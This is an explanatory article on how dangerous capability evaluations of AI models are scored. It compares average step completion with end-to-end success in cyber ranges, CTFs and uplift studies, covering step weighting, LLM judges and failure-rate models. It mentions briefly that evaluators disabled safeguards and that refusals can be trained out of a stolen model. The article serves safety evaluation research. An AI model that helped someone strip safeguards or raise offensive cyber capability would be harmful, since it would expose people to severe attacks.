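# Partial-progress metrics versus end-to-end success in dangerous capability evaluations

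## How are dangerous capabilities tested and scored?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm, such as breaking into a company's network or making a biological weapon. AI developers test their own models, and government institutes and specialist firms test them too, often in a short window before release. Evaluators cannot, for example, let an amateur make a pathogen to find out whether a model's advice works, so they score the model on safer tasks that use the same knowledge and skills.

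Much of the disagreement over what a result means comes from the scoring, because the same attempts can look reassuring under one metric and alarming under another. Evaluators can measure how far a model gets on average, how often it finishes, whether it ever finishes, or how much it helps a person at each stage.

### From a result to a decision

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) explains the purpose of these tests. A developer can justify releasing a model without safeguards if the model is too weak to add much to anyone's ability to do severe harm. Once the model is too capable for that justification to hold, the developer needs safeguards. Evaluations are meant to show when a model is getting close to that point. A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk at which a developer or regulator has said that stronger safeguards or a halt must follow.

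Many developers have published safety frameworks that include such commitments in if-then form. For instance, if a model can give novices meaningful help with weapons of mass destruction, the developer will tighten its security, restrict access and monitor use. Companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on evaluations, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risk.

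Test results can support the claim that a model is below a threshold (rule-out evidence) or that it has crossed one (rule-in evidence). In practice, developers often act without having established either. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers applied heightened safeguards in 2025 because a new model had set off an early warning, or because they could not exclude that further testing would show it had crossed the threshold. Similarly, in August 2026 OpenAI stepped up the testing of its safeguards and security controls because preliminary results for Astra, a model it had not yet released, were strong enough that it could not rule out "Critical", the top level in its framework, for cyber attacks. A failure to rule out can therefore burden a developer nearly as much as a positive finding, and a low score is useful as rule-out evidence only if the test measures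 the relevant capability.

Developers cannot run evaluations continuously, so they set the pass mark below the real threshold to leave themselves time to prepare. The DeepMind researchers also want tests to measure gradual improvement, not only pass or fail. This would help developers prepare too, since a test that every model fails until one passes gives no advance warning.

### Four kinds of test

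A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained security puzzle that a model solves by retrieving a hidden string of characters, the "flag". Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), pointed out that CTFs are attractive because a computer can grade the answer by checking whether the strings match. But a model one step away from the flag scores zero, the same as a model that got nowhere, so evaluators may add checkpoints or read the logs to see how far the model went.

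A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. In AISI's ranges, the machines and their weaknesses form a chain, and the attacker starts with a foothold in the network. Ranges resemble a real company's systems more closely than CTFs do, with more machines and more dead ends, though AISI's early ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

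Tests of autonomous work measure whether a model can carry a long job through without human guidance. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers software tasks along with simplified versions of AI research and of self-replication, in which a model copies itself onto other computers. Evaluators often sum up such results as a time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. (The same measure works for cyber tasks, where AISI found that the 50% horizon had grown from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025.)

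Human uplift studies compare people who work with a model against people who work without one. In one study, AISI found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with a group using only the internet. Because these are odds, the share of people who succeeded rose by a smaller factor. Risk models divide a real project into stages, such as gaining access or acquiring materials, and writing a protocol is only one of them. Per-stage uplift is how much a model raises the chance of success, or lowers the cost, at one stage compared with working without it.

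The choice of test can change the result even when the puzzles stay the same. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organisation RAND, reused a set of CTFs from an earlier uplift study. Participants in that study had up to eight hours and access to the chatbots of August 2025. The chatbots gave them no statistically significant uplift, and they almost never solved the harder puzzles. In 2026 the researchers gave the same puzzles to Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's models act on a computer directly, and it solved every one in under an hour with little guidance. The models were newer, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of having the AI, rather than a person, carry out the work. Still, treating the uplift study's results as an upper limit on what the technology could do would have been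 badly wrong within a year.

### Runs, budgets and steps

A model's output is partly random, so two attempts from the same starting point can turn out differently. Evaluators therefore repeat each task. A run is one independent attempt, which starts fresh and ends when the model succeeds, quits or uses up its budget. AISI usually did ten runs per task in its trends report, and many later tests use five.

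The budget is mostly a token budget, which caps the text a model may process in one run and so the computing it may use. (A token is a short word or a piece of a longer one.) Its size can decide the result. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared models at the budgets published tests typically allow and at much larger ones. On a set of hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million tokens to 10 million raised the success rate by about 12 percentage points on average. On a software benchmark whose usual budget was already large, nearly doubling the budget added 0.3 points. On AISI's CTFs, all ten models examined were still improving when they reached the cap of 50 million tokens, so their scores are lower bounds on their ability. Because a model may fail a run only because it ran out of tokens, McFadyen and colleagues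 recommend that evaluators report performance as a curve over budgets rather than a single figure.

To give credit for unfinished runs, test designers divide the task into steps, the small actions or results that lead to the goal. A milestone is a larger checkpoint that groups several steps. The Last Ones, an AISI range that simulates an attack on a company network, has 32 steps in nine milestones, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. The terms are used loosely, and McFadyen and colleagues themselves call the 32 steps "milestones" in one place, so a reader comparing two scores should first check the size of the unit.

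### Drawing out full ability

To find out what a model could do for a determined user, evaluators give it tools, try different instructions, train it further or raise its budget. This is called elicitation. DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* aims for roughly the effort that a motivated bad actor would make, but acknowledges that nobody has settled how much is enough. It cites a case in which tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques improved performance on a cyber benchmark by up to 20 times. A low score after weak elicitation is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous capability, whether evaluators measure partial progress or end-to-end success.

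A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse the test, and its score would then measure its refusals rather than its ability. Someone who stole the model could remove those refusals with a little further training. Evaluators may therefore switch the safeguards off, as AISI did for the tests described in its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). These results describe the models' underlying ability, and AISI warns that they do not reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as in public use.

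### Ten runs, four scores

In this invented example, an evaluator gives one model a task with ten steps that it must complete in order, and starts ten runs with equal token budgets.

| Run | Steps completed | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Model gave up |
| 2 | 10 | Finished the task |
| 3 | 4 | Model gave up |
| 4 | 7 | Token budget ran out |
| 5 | 4 | Model gave up |
| 6 | 3 | Model gave up |
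| 7 | 10 | Finished the task |
| 8 | 4 | Token budget ran out |
| 9 | 10 | Finished the task |
| 10 | 4 | Model gave up |

Four common scores turn this record into four quite different headlines.

| Score | What it measures | Result | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average steps completed | Mean number of steps achieved, over all runs | 6 of 10 | "Model gets 60% of the way" |
| Completion rate | Share of runs that finished the whole task | 3 of 10 | "Model fails seven times in ten" |
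| Best-of-ten completion | Whether at least one of the ten runs finished | Yes | "Model can do the whole task" |
| Pass rate at each step | Share of the runs reaching a step that got past it | 44% at step 5, at least 75% elsewhere | "One hard step holds model back" |

All the headlines are accurate, but the average doesn't match any actual run, because no run stopped after step 6. Six runs stalled at step 4 or 5, three completed every step, and one got further than step 5 but didn't finish.

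The third score, generally called best-of-n completion, depends heavily on n, the number of runs. An evaluator who stopped after run 1 would have reported that the model could not do the task, but one more run would have reversed that finding. To compare tests with different numbers of runs, evaluators use pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of k runs succeeds.

The pass rates take a little more arithmetic. All ten runs reached step 4 and nine got past it, or 90%. Of those nine, four got past step 5, or 44%. Four runs reached step 8 and three got past it, or 75%. No run failed anywhere else. Multiplying the pass rates together gives

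0.90 × 0.44 × 0.75 ≈ 0.30,

which is the completion rate again. The pass rates therefore hold all the information in the completion rate, and they also locate the bottleneck, the step at which most attempts fail. Here it is step 5. The denominator needs watching: if the evaluator divided by all ten runs instead, step 5 would score 40% and step 8 only 30%, and step 8 would look like the harder of the two, although most of the runs that reached it got through.

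A bottleneck matters because a person might be able to clear it. If someone with modest expertise got the model past step 5 whenever it reached that step, and the stalled runs then went as the other four did, the completion rate would rise from 30% to about 68% (0.90 × 0.75). Four runs are thin evidence for that forecast, but an evaluator worried about skilled people using the model should not take much comfort from the 30%.

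Real results can look much like the invented ones. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 of its 32 steps. Reports also use different measures for different sets of tasks. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gives an average success rate of 59% on one set of cyber tasks. For another set, it gives the number of challenges the model solved at least once, which was 20 of 22. The second figure looks far higher, but a model could reach it while failing most of its runs.

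Whether the model in the invented record crosses a risk threshold depends on the rule. It meets "completes at least half the steps on average" and "can finish at all", but not "finishes more often than not" or "gets past every step at least half the time". An evaluator who picks the rule after seeing the runs can therefore reach either verdict. This is a good reason to follow *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) and set thresholds while designing a test, before there are results, which also means choosing the score in advance.

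## What counts as a step, and how much should each step count?

Choosing a score in advance also means deciding what it counts. A completion rate needs only a definition of finishing, while an average of steps needs a list of steps, a way to judge whether a run achieved each one, and a rule for how much each one counts. Test authors have considerable freedom in these choices, which can move a score by tens of percentage points even if the model does exactly the same thing.

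### From a known solution to a list of steps

Authors usually derive the steps from a known solution. DeepRed, a benchmark from Delft University of Technology, consists of ten CTF machines, virtual computers that a model must break into and then take over completely. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) picked only machines for which a human player had published a write-up of the solution. They divided each write-up into a sequence of yes-or-no checkpoints, such as identifying a service, recovering a password or gaining administrator rights. A run earns one point for each checkpoint, whatever tools the model used to reach it.

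A write-up records what one player thought worth mentioning. It may leave out some of the reasoning, combine several actions in one sentence or describe only one of several routes. Al-Kaswan and colleagues acknowledge that any such gap affects the scores, though they saw no alternative routes in the runs they graded by hand.

They tested ten commercially available models, none costing more than $5 per million input tokens or $10 per million output tokens. Each model attempted each machine three times, with a cap of 60 actions per run. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored highest, completing an average of 35% of checkpoints. Four models scored between 20% and 22%, and the weakest scored 5%. The models made most of their progress in the first 20 actions, after which they tended to repeat commands that had already failed or start over.

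In preliminary testing, no model captured the final flag on any of the ten machines. For the main runs, Al-Kaswan and colleagues report checkpoint averages but not the number of flags captured, so the 35% is compatible with completing no machines or several. The models are also well behind today's best, so the figures are more useful as an example of scoring than as a measure of current ability.

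The number of steps per task varies a lot between tests. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) uses three to five, because an earlier benchmark often had fewer than three, which hid where runs failed. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of general computer use, averages about 27, and AISI's range The Last Ones has 32.

### Judging whether a run achieved a step

When a step leaves a trace that a program can find, a program usually checks whether the step was completed. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives models 46 long technical tasks, and a program inspects the files, outputs and test results on the machine at the end of each run. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses cyber ranges, and its program similarly looks for evidence from the running systems before it accepts a model's report of success.

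Other steps can be checked only by reading the log of what the model did. For DeepRed, four human raters graded 60 logs, with two raters per log. Each log took them several hours at first and just under an hour once they knew the machines. To avoid grading every run by hand, the researchers had one AI model summarise each log and another judge the summary against the list of checkpoints.

Cohen's kappa measures agreement between raters, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The human raters averaged 0.78 with one another, and the best pairing of summariser and judge reached 0.72 with the humans. But when the judge in that pair, Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked from a different model's summaries, its agreement fell to 0.38, and every judge scored below zero when Grok 4.1 Fast wrote the summaries. The researchers' explanation is that a weak summary loses or distorts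 the evidence before the judge sees it. Evaluators therefore need to check the summariser and judge together against human labels, since even a good judge can't recover what the summary left out.

Other tests are designed to limit how much a bad judge can distort the score. In *OSWorld 2.0*, model judgments account for 11.53% of the total score and never for more than half of the score on any one task. *SecRespond* (2026), which tests how well AI agents investigate a break-in and plan a response, averages the verdicts of three AI judges. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) lets the judge abstain if the log doesn't contain enough evidence either way.

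### How the cut changes the score

Dividing the task into steps differently would change the average score in the previous section's invented record of ten runs. The average was 6 of 10 steps, or 60%, and every run completed steps 1 to 3. If the task's author had split each of those three easy steps in two, the task would have 13 steps, every run would gain three, and the average would be 9 of 13, or 69%. Splitting steps 8 to 10 instead, which only three runs completed, would give an average of 6.9 of 13, or 53%. The completion rate is 30% in all three cases.

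More generally, suppose the average is a share A of K equally weighted steps, and the author's splitting adds m extra steps, each of which a share p of the runs achieves. The new average is

(K × A + m × p) / (K + m).

Splitting moves the score towards p, so it raises the score whenever the extra steps are easier than average. With enough splitting, an author could bring the score as close to p as they liked.

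The way steps are grouped can change real results even more. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 110 office tasks, such as researching and laying out a slide presentation for a school class. It divided each task into milestones and each milestone into steps, averaging about 25 steps per task. The best agent, Perplexity's Comet, got four very different scores for the same work.

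| What earns credit | Comet's score |
|---|---|
| Tasks with every step correct | 2.7% |
| Milestones with every step correct | 35.4% |
| Steps correct, as a share of all steps in the task | 64.7% |
| Steps correct within each milestone, averaged over milestones | 70.0% |

The last two rows use the same verdicts on the same steps and differ only in how they weight them. Counting by step gives more weight to milestones with more steps, so Comet's lower score on that count means it tended to do worse on those milestones. One of its slide decks scored 59% by steps and 54% by the milestone average, yet Gill and colleagues judged it practically unusable because the layout was a mess. Comet fully completed only 14% of the deck's milestones, which in this case was a better guide to the deck's quality.

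An agent can earn credit on some steps by doing nothing. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on Macs, some checks confirm that the agent left existing files alone, so an agent that never completed a task still scored above zero. This breaks a sensible rule from *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks: a run with no relevant progress should score 0 and a perfect run should score 1.

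### How much each step should count

Equal weights look neutral, but they make ten minutes of routine work worth as much as a day of hard research if each happens to be one step. Li and colleagues allow for unequal weights. If a model earns a score r between 0 and 1 on each subtask, and the subtask has weight w, the score for the run is

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K).

The weights are equal by default, but the authors give the final goal more weight where they think a task needs it. Credit within a subtask can be all-or-nothing, as when a program either passes its tests or doesn't, or graded, as when the score depends on how closely the model reproduces a published result. In many tasks, most of the credit is for hidden, harder cases, so that a model can't score well by fixing only the examples it can see.

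Other benchmarks weight steps by how much a failure would matter. *VibeLifeBench* (2026), a test of AI personal assistants, gives its largest weights to safety checks, so that an agent that leaks personal information can't make up for it by doing many routine chores. A stricter option is a gate, which gives a whole group of steps 0 if a critical step scores 0. *PPT-Eval* uses a softer version because the strict rule often wiped out real partial progress. In dangerous capability evaluations, a gate makes sense when the other steps are worthless without the critical one, but less sense when a human accomplice could complete that step.

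Another natural unit is the time an expert would need. The AI evaluation organisation METR already measures whole tasks this way when it estimates a model's time horizon, as Li and colleagues describe. An author could measure steps the same way. Suppose that an expert would need half an hour for each of steps 1 to 4 in the invented record, eight hours for step 5 and two hours for each of the rest, or 20 hours in all. The ten runs then average 8.55 hours' worth of work, or 43% of the total.

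| Rule for counting | Average over the same ten runs |
|---|---|
| Steps 1 to 3 each split in two | 69% |
| Ten steps with equal weight | 60% |
| Steps 8 to 10 each split in two | 53% |
| Half of all the credit for the last step | 47% |
| Credit in proportion to expert hours | 43% |

If steps are weighted by the hours a human would need, splitting a step doesn't change its total weight, because the pieces add up to the same time. But someone has to estimate those hours, and human time is an imperfect guide to how hard a step is for a model. A search through thousands of files might take a person all day and a model a few minutes.

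### SOLVE+ and the hardest step

Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* describes how to rate the difficulty of a simulated attack so that hard steps dominate the score. The test's designers assign the rating before any model attempts the attack. The scale refers to human ability, so a challenge rated below 4 is within reach of a newcomer to security research, and one rated 9 or above requires top skills. For each step, the designers rate five capabilities, including finding weaknesses in software and avoiding detection. They rate a sixth, planning, once for the whole scenario.

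Each point on the scale stands for a roughly exponential rise in difficulty. To combine the ratings c₁ to cₙ for one step, the formula therefore turns them into difficulties, adds these up and turns the sum back into a rating:

step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^cₙ − (n − 1)).

The last term cancels the 1 that a capability rated at zero would otherwise add. A step with ratings of 3.0 and 1.9 comes to

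ln(20.1 + 6.7 − 1) = ln 25.8 ≈ 3.2,

and a step with two ratings of 3.0 comes to

ln(20.1 + 20.1 − 1) = ln 39.2 ≈ 3.7.

An average of the ratings would have given 2.45 and 3.0, and a sum would have given 4.9 and 6.0.

The same formula combines the step scores into a scenario score, to which Irregular adds a fifth of the planning score. The formula makes it hard to inflate the scenario score by adding easy steps. If a scenario has one step at 3.0, a second step at 3.0 raises the combined score to about 3.7, whereas a step at 1.0 raises it only to about 3.1. It would take around eleven steps at 1.0 to match one at 3.0.

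Easy and moderately difficult steps can still add up. Irregular's worked example is a ten-step scenario that imitates a Russian espionage group's operations. The hardest step scores 3.4 and the whole scenario scores 5.4. Planning accounts for 0.84 of the difference, so the other nine steps must contribute about 1.2 points.

SOLVE+ rates the test, not the model's run, so a model that completes nine steps and fails the hardest has no SOLVE+ score of its own. Irregular recommends using the ratings of individual steps to see where a model succeeds and fails, and treats the rating of a completed step as a rough guide to how much the model could help its user. An evaluator would learn more from this than from a count of steps, but it depends on human ratings. Irregular calls the scale subjective and tries to keep it consistent by using written descriptions of the scores and peer review.

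### Why a run failed

Even a well-weighted score doesn't show why a run stopped where it did. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) identify the earliest point in a task at which a model could use the capability the task is meant to test. They call this point the gating checkpoint, and they call reaching it exposure. For instance, a memory task tests memory only in runs where the model has found what it has to remember.

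Their main task works like that. A model must find a value on a small simulated network, carry out a series of other actions and then use the value again to get the final result. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15 runs and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash in only 5. Nine of Flash's ten failures happened before it found the value, so they weren't caused by poor memory, as a reader might assume from the overall scores. Flash finished 5 of the 6 runs in which it found the value.

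The researchers found a possible cause in the logs. Flash often kept trying to log in to one service when it should have been reading what the others offered. To test this explanation, they generated 92 new versions of the task and ran Flash three times on each: once with no extra message, once with a hint about which kind of service was which, and once with a placebo message as long as the hint but with no useful information. The hint didn't reveal the value or where to find it.

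Software crashes spoiled five placebo runs, leaving 87 pairs to compare. Flash found the value in 95.4% of the runs with the hint and 65.5% of those with the placebo. In 32 pairs, only one of the two runs found the value, and in 29 of those it was the run with the hint. A split that uneven would be extremely unlikely if the hint made no difference (p ≈ 0.000003). Success on the whole task also rose, from 64.4% with the placebo to 94.3% with the hint. Across all three conditions, Flash completed the task in 97.6% of the runs in which it had found the value.

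The researchers repeated the same experiment with the newer Gemini 3.7 Flash, and the effect reversed. The newer model found the value in 98.9% of the placebo runs but only 79.1% of the runs with the hint. It finished the task in 36.1% of the runs in which it had found the value. The experiment doesn't establish why the hint made the model less likely to find the value, or what went wrong later in the task.

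A failed run is evidence about a capability only if the model got far enough to use it. If most runs stop before that point, a low completion rate can't rule out any capability needed later, but it also doesn't show that the model would have done well. The runs that get through may be unusual. This matters for the forecast in the previous section, which assumes that once a person helps the model past a bottleneck, the stalled runs go as well as the others. That assumption held for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which finished 86 of the 88 runs in which it had the hint and found the value. The same help would have made things worse for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

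The results for the two models also show that a step score and a completion rate can rank models in opposite orders. With the placebo, the newer model found the value more often than the older one (98.9% against 65.5%) but finished the task less often (44.0% against 64.4%). An evaluator who gave most of the credit for early steps would have rated the newer model stronger at this task, though Shao and colleagues treat comparisons between the models as descriptive only.

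A model can succeed at a task without reaching the step the task was designed to test. In another of the tasks, Shao and colleagues wanted to see how a model would react when a retry also gave an unclear result. None of the 20 runs got that far, because the models switched to a different approach after the first unclear result. The high success rates were therefore irrelevant to the intended comparison.

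### The case for step scores, and the objections

Step scores are attractive mainly because they show progress before any model succeeds. Ten of the 17 models that Li and colleagues tested completed none of the 46 tasks in full, so only their average credit can distinguish them. Neither Kimi K2.6 nor Grok 4.20 reached 95% of the credit on any task, but Kimi averaged 0.25 and came close on five tasks, while Grok averaged 0.10. Across all the models, 50 runs earned at least 95% of the credit and another 90 earned between 75% and 95%. Li and colleagues expect such near-misses to be an early sign of future successes, which is plausible, but a single round of testing can't confirm it.

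Step scores also help explain why runs fall short. In the same tests, 79% of the runs that scored below 95% ended because the 90-minute limit ran out while the model was still working. In 14 other runs, the model stopped early on its own with at least 75% of the credit, apparently treating the task as finished. More time might help some of the runs that hit the limit, but it wouldn't help those in which the model had already stopped.

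One objection is that the units are arbitrary. This matters less when evaluators compare models on the same list of steps, but if one model is better at the early steps and another at the late ones, a change of weights can still reverse their order. In the tests by Li and colleagues, rankings by average credit and by pass rate agreed only moderately (a rank correlation of 0.74). A better remedy is to publish the pass rate for every step, so that readers can apply their own weights. *SecRespond* instead averages all the checkpoints that test the same capability into one score, so extra checkpoints don't give that capability more weight. Neither remedy fixes an absolute rule such as "completes half the steps", which depends entirely on how the author divided the task into steps.

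A model may also find a route that the task's designers didn't plan, and lose credit for the steps it skipped. Al-Kaswan and colleagues recommend a separate list of checkpoints for each known route, which doesn't help with unknown ones. *OSWorld 2.0* checks the computer's final state against all the checkpoints, in no fixed order. This allows for different routes but can miss a completed step that leaves no trace in the final state. Whatever the method, a run that reaches the final goal should get full marks, since an attacker who took a shortcut would do just as much harm.

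Automatic graders also make mistakes. Those built by Gill and colleagues agreed with a human expert on 82% of the steps compared. Wrongly generous and wrongly harsh verdicts partly cancel out in an average, but not when success means passing every step. A grader that wrongly failed 2% of correct steps, independently, would fail a flawless 25-step run about 40% of the time. CTFs and cyber ranges can largely avoid this problem by checking the final flag or objective directly, and there the completion rate is usually more trustworthy than the average step score.

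## What does an average of steps completed say about finishing the task?

If a model must do a task's steps in order, the average number of steps completed only loosely limits what the completion rate could be. A more precise estimate requires an assumption about where runs stop.

### The range that arithmetic allows

Suppose a task has n steps, the runs completed an average of M, and a share C of them finished. Each finished run adds n steps to the total, and each of the others adds between 0 and n − 1. The average is therefore at least C × n and at most n − 1 + C, which gives

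max(0, M − (n − 1)) ≤ C ≤ M/n.

An average of 22 out of 32 steps is consistent with any completion rate from 0 to 69%. The rate is 69% if that share of runs finish and the rest fail at the first step. It is 0% if no run finishes, for example because every run stops after step 22. The completion rate can be zero for any average up to 31 steps, so a model could complete 97% of the steps on average and never finish the task.

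The average number of steps completed also equals the sum of the shares of runs that completed each step. In the invented record of ten runs, those shares are 100% for steps 1 to 3, 90% for step 4, 40% for steps 5 to 7 and 30% for steps 8 to 10, which add up to 6. On a graph of these shares, the average is the area under the line and the completion rate is the line's height at the last step, so two sets of runs can have the same average but very different completion rates.

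### If every step is equally hard

The simplest assumption is that a model passes each step with the same probability p, whatever happened earlier, and that one failed step ends the run. The chance of completing the first k steps is then p^k, so

completion rate = p^n,

average steps completed = p + p² + … + p^n = p(1 − p^n)/(1 − p).

For a task with 32 steps, this gives:

| Pass rate at each step | Average steps completed | Completion rate |
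|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.90 | 8.7 | 3% |
| 0.95 | 15.3 | 19% |
| 0.98 | 23.3 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 27.2 | 72% |

The completion rate stays low until the per-step pass rate is high, then rises quickly. Raising the pass rate from 0.80 to 0.90 more than doubles the average number of steps completed but leaves the completion rate at 3%, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.98 adds 33 percentage points to the completion rate. Each extra step raises the average, but a run must pass every step to finish, so the completion rate is the product of all 32 pass rates. A model that completes half the steps on average finishes the task only about 22% of the time.

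The same formula implies that a model has probability s of finishing a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses it to argue that small gains on short tasks can hide large gains on long ones. At a per-step pass rate of 0.98, a model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 34 steps. At 0.99, the length rises to about 69 steps.

This relates to an older dispute about whether AI abilities appear suddenly as models grow. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps came from all-or-nothing scores and that smoother measures showed steady improvement. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) objects that the smoother measure may not capture what matters. A model that answers 2724 when the correct sum is 9724 gets credit for three of four digits but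 is off by 7,000. Partial credit on a simulated attack has the same weakness. It can reveal progress that the completion rate misses, but it doesn't make a sudden rise in completed attacks any less real.

### If one step is much harder than the rest

Now suppose a model always passes every step except step 23, which it passes with probability b. Its average is 22 + 10b steps and its completion rate is b. As models improved, their average would rise to 22 and stay there, perhaps through several releases, until one of them could pass step 23. A model that passed it reliably would average 32. The plateau would not show how soon such a model would arrive.

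The position of the bottleneck matters as much as its difficulty. All four of these patterns produce an average of 22 out of 32 steps:

| Where runs stop | Completion rate |
|---|---|
| 31% fail at step 1 and the rest finish | 69% |
| Every step has the same pass rate, about 97.6% | 46% |
| Five in eight fail at step 17 and the rest finish | 38% |
| All fail at step 23 | 0% |

Late bottlenecks are common enough in practice to matter. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) measured how often robot-control systems reached a quarter, half, three quarters and all of a task's milestones. On a task that involved handing over a microphone, several systems reached three quarters of the milestones in more than 88% of runs, but one of them finished in 44% and another in 98%. The three-quarters rate alone would have hidden that difference. On a block-arranging task, two systems almost never finished, so their completion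 rates would have hidden that one reached three quarters of the milestones in 40% of runs and the other in only 6%.

Computer-use agents show a similar pattern in *OSWorld 2.0*. The strong agents all reached similar partial scores using few resources, and Claude Opus 4.7 outperformed GPT-5.5 mostly because it turned more of that progress into finished tasks.

A bottleneck can also come before the capability under test, as in the memory task that Shao and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash. Likewise, Claude Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary IT sections of AISI's Cooling Tower, a range for attacks on industrial control systems, and did not finish it.

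### Ord's half-life

Equal steps would be a reasonable default if agents really failed at a steady rate. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that they roughly do, measuring the length of a task by the time a human would need. If an agent's half-life is h, its chance of finishing a task of length t is

0.5^(t/h).

The half-life is the same as the 50% time horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggests this is because a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any of them fails the whole task. On this view, the chance of success is the same whether an author divides an hour's work into six steps or sixty.

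Ord used data from METR's tests on 170 tasks, mostly in software. A half-life curve appeared to fit the results about as well as METR's own curve, with one adjustable number per agent instead of two. Ord judged the fit by eye and called for a formal comparison. If the half-life theory is right, the 80% time horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise.

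A constant failure rate looks like a worse fit across models. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, while a constant failure rate predicts a ratio of about three. If the difference were just noise, some models should have had ratios below the prediction. But part of the difference was an artefact. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that a mistake in the curve fitting had lowered the 80% horizons of all models, and that errors in the estimated task lengths probably lower them too.

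The human results also fitted badly. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. They may have been better at repairing earlier mistakes, but Ord pointed out that mixing people of different abilities could produce the same pattern.

### Does the failure rate change during a task?

Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which lets the failure rate change with the length of the task. The chance of success is

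exp(−(t/λ)^κ),

where λ sets the time scale and κ the shape. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1, falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1, and rises if κ is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, with the leading ones between 0.6 and 0.9 and humans at about 0.37. This persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, to abandon the constant rate in February 2026. If Hamilton's curve is right, agents do better than the half-life predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon, and worse on shorter ones.

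It is unclear which curve to use. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve was the better fit for seven models and METR's logistic curve for another seven, and METR found that both predicted results on unseen groups of tasks about equally well. Their estimates differ widely at the extremes. By Ord's account, the Weibull estimate of the task length that an agent completes 99% of the time is a twentieth of the logistic estimate.

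Ord also raised a deeper problem in a 2025 footnote: METR's curves compare different tasks, and the hard ones drop out first. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the other half. Its overall success rate falls by 28% over the first hour of task length but by only 9% from five hours to six, although the failure rate never changes within any task.

Repeated runs can help separate the two explanations. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that when an agent attempted one of METR's tasks several times, the runs all passed or all failed in 83% of cases. If the runs were independent and success depended only on the agent and the length of the task, the figure would be about 60%. Tasks of the same length evidently differ a lot in difficulty for a given agent.

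*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses this agreement between runs to test whether the failure rate is constant within each task. If it is, two separate one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, so two successes on a one-hour task should be as common as one success on a two-hour task. If they are more common, the second hour must be riskier than the first.

Zhao found no clear sign of a falling failure rate for any model, and found signs of a rising one for the five most capable models in METR's older data set. In the newer data set, nine of ten leading models showed signs of a rising rate in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The test also assumes that a two-hour task behaves like a one-hour task continued for another hour. If longer tasks are harder per minute, that would also produce a rising failure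 rate. To check this, researchers would have to test agents on the same task at several lengths.

So Ord's reason for giving up the constant rate was weaker than it seemed, but the constant rate is still a poor basis for turning an average of steps completed into a completion rate. It remains useful as a baseline for comparing results.

### What happens after a mistake

Studies of individual runs show more directly that steps aren't independent. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In software engineering, an agent's next action was wrong 3% of the time after a correct action and 40% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5% and 58%.

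However, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of the runs in which they made a mistake. The share was 72% in software engineering, where failing tests and error messages expose mistakes, and only 19% in computer use.

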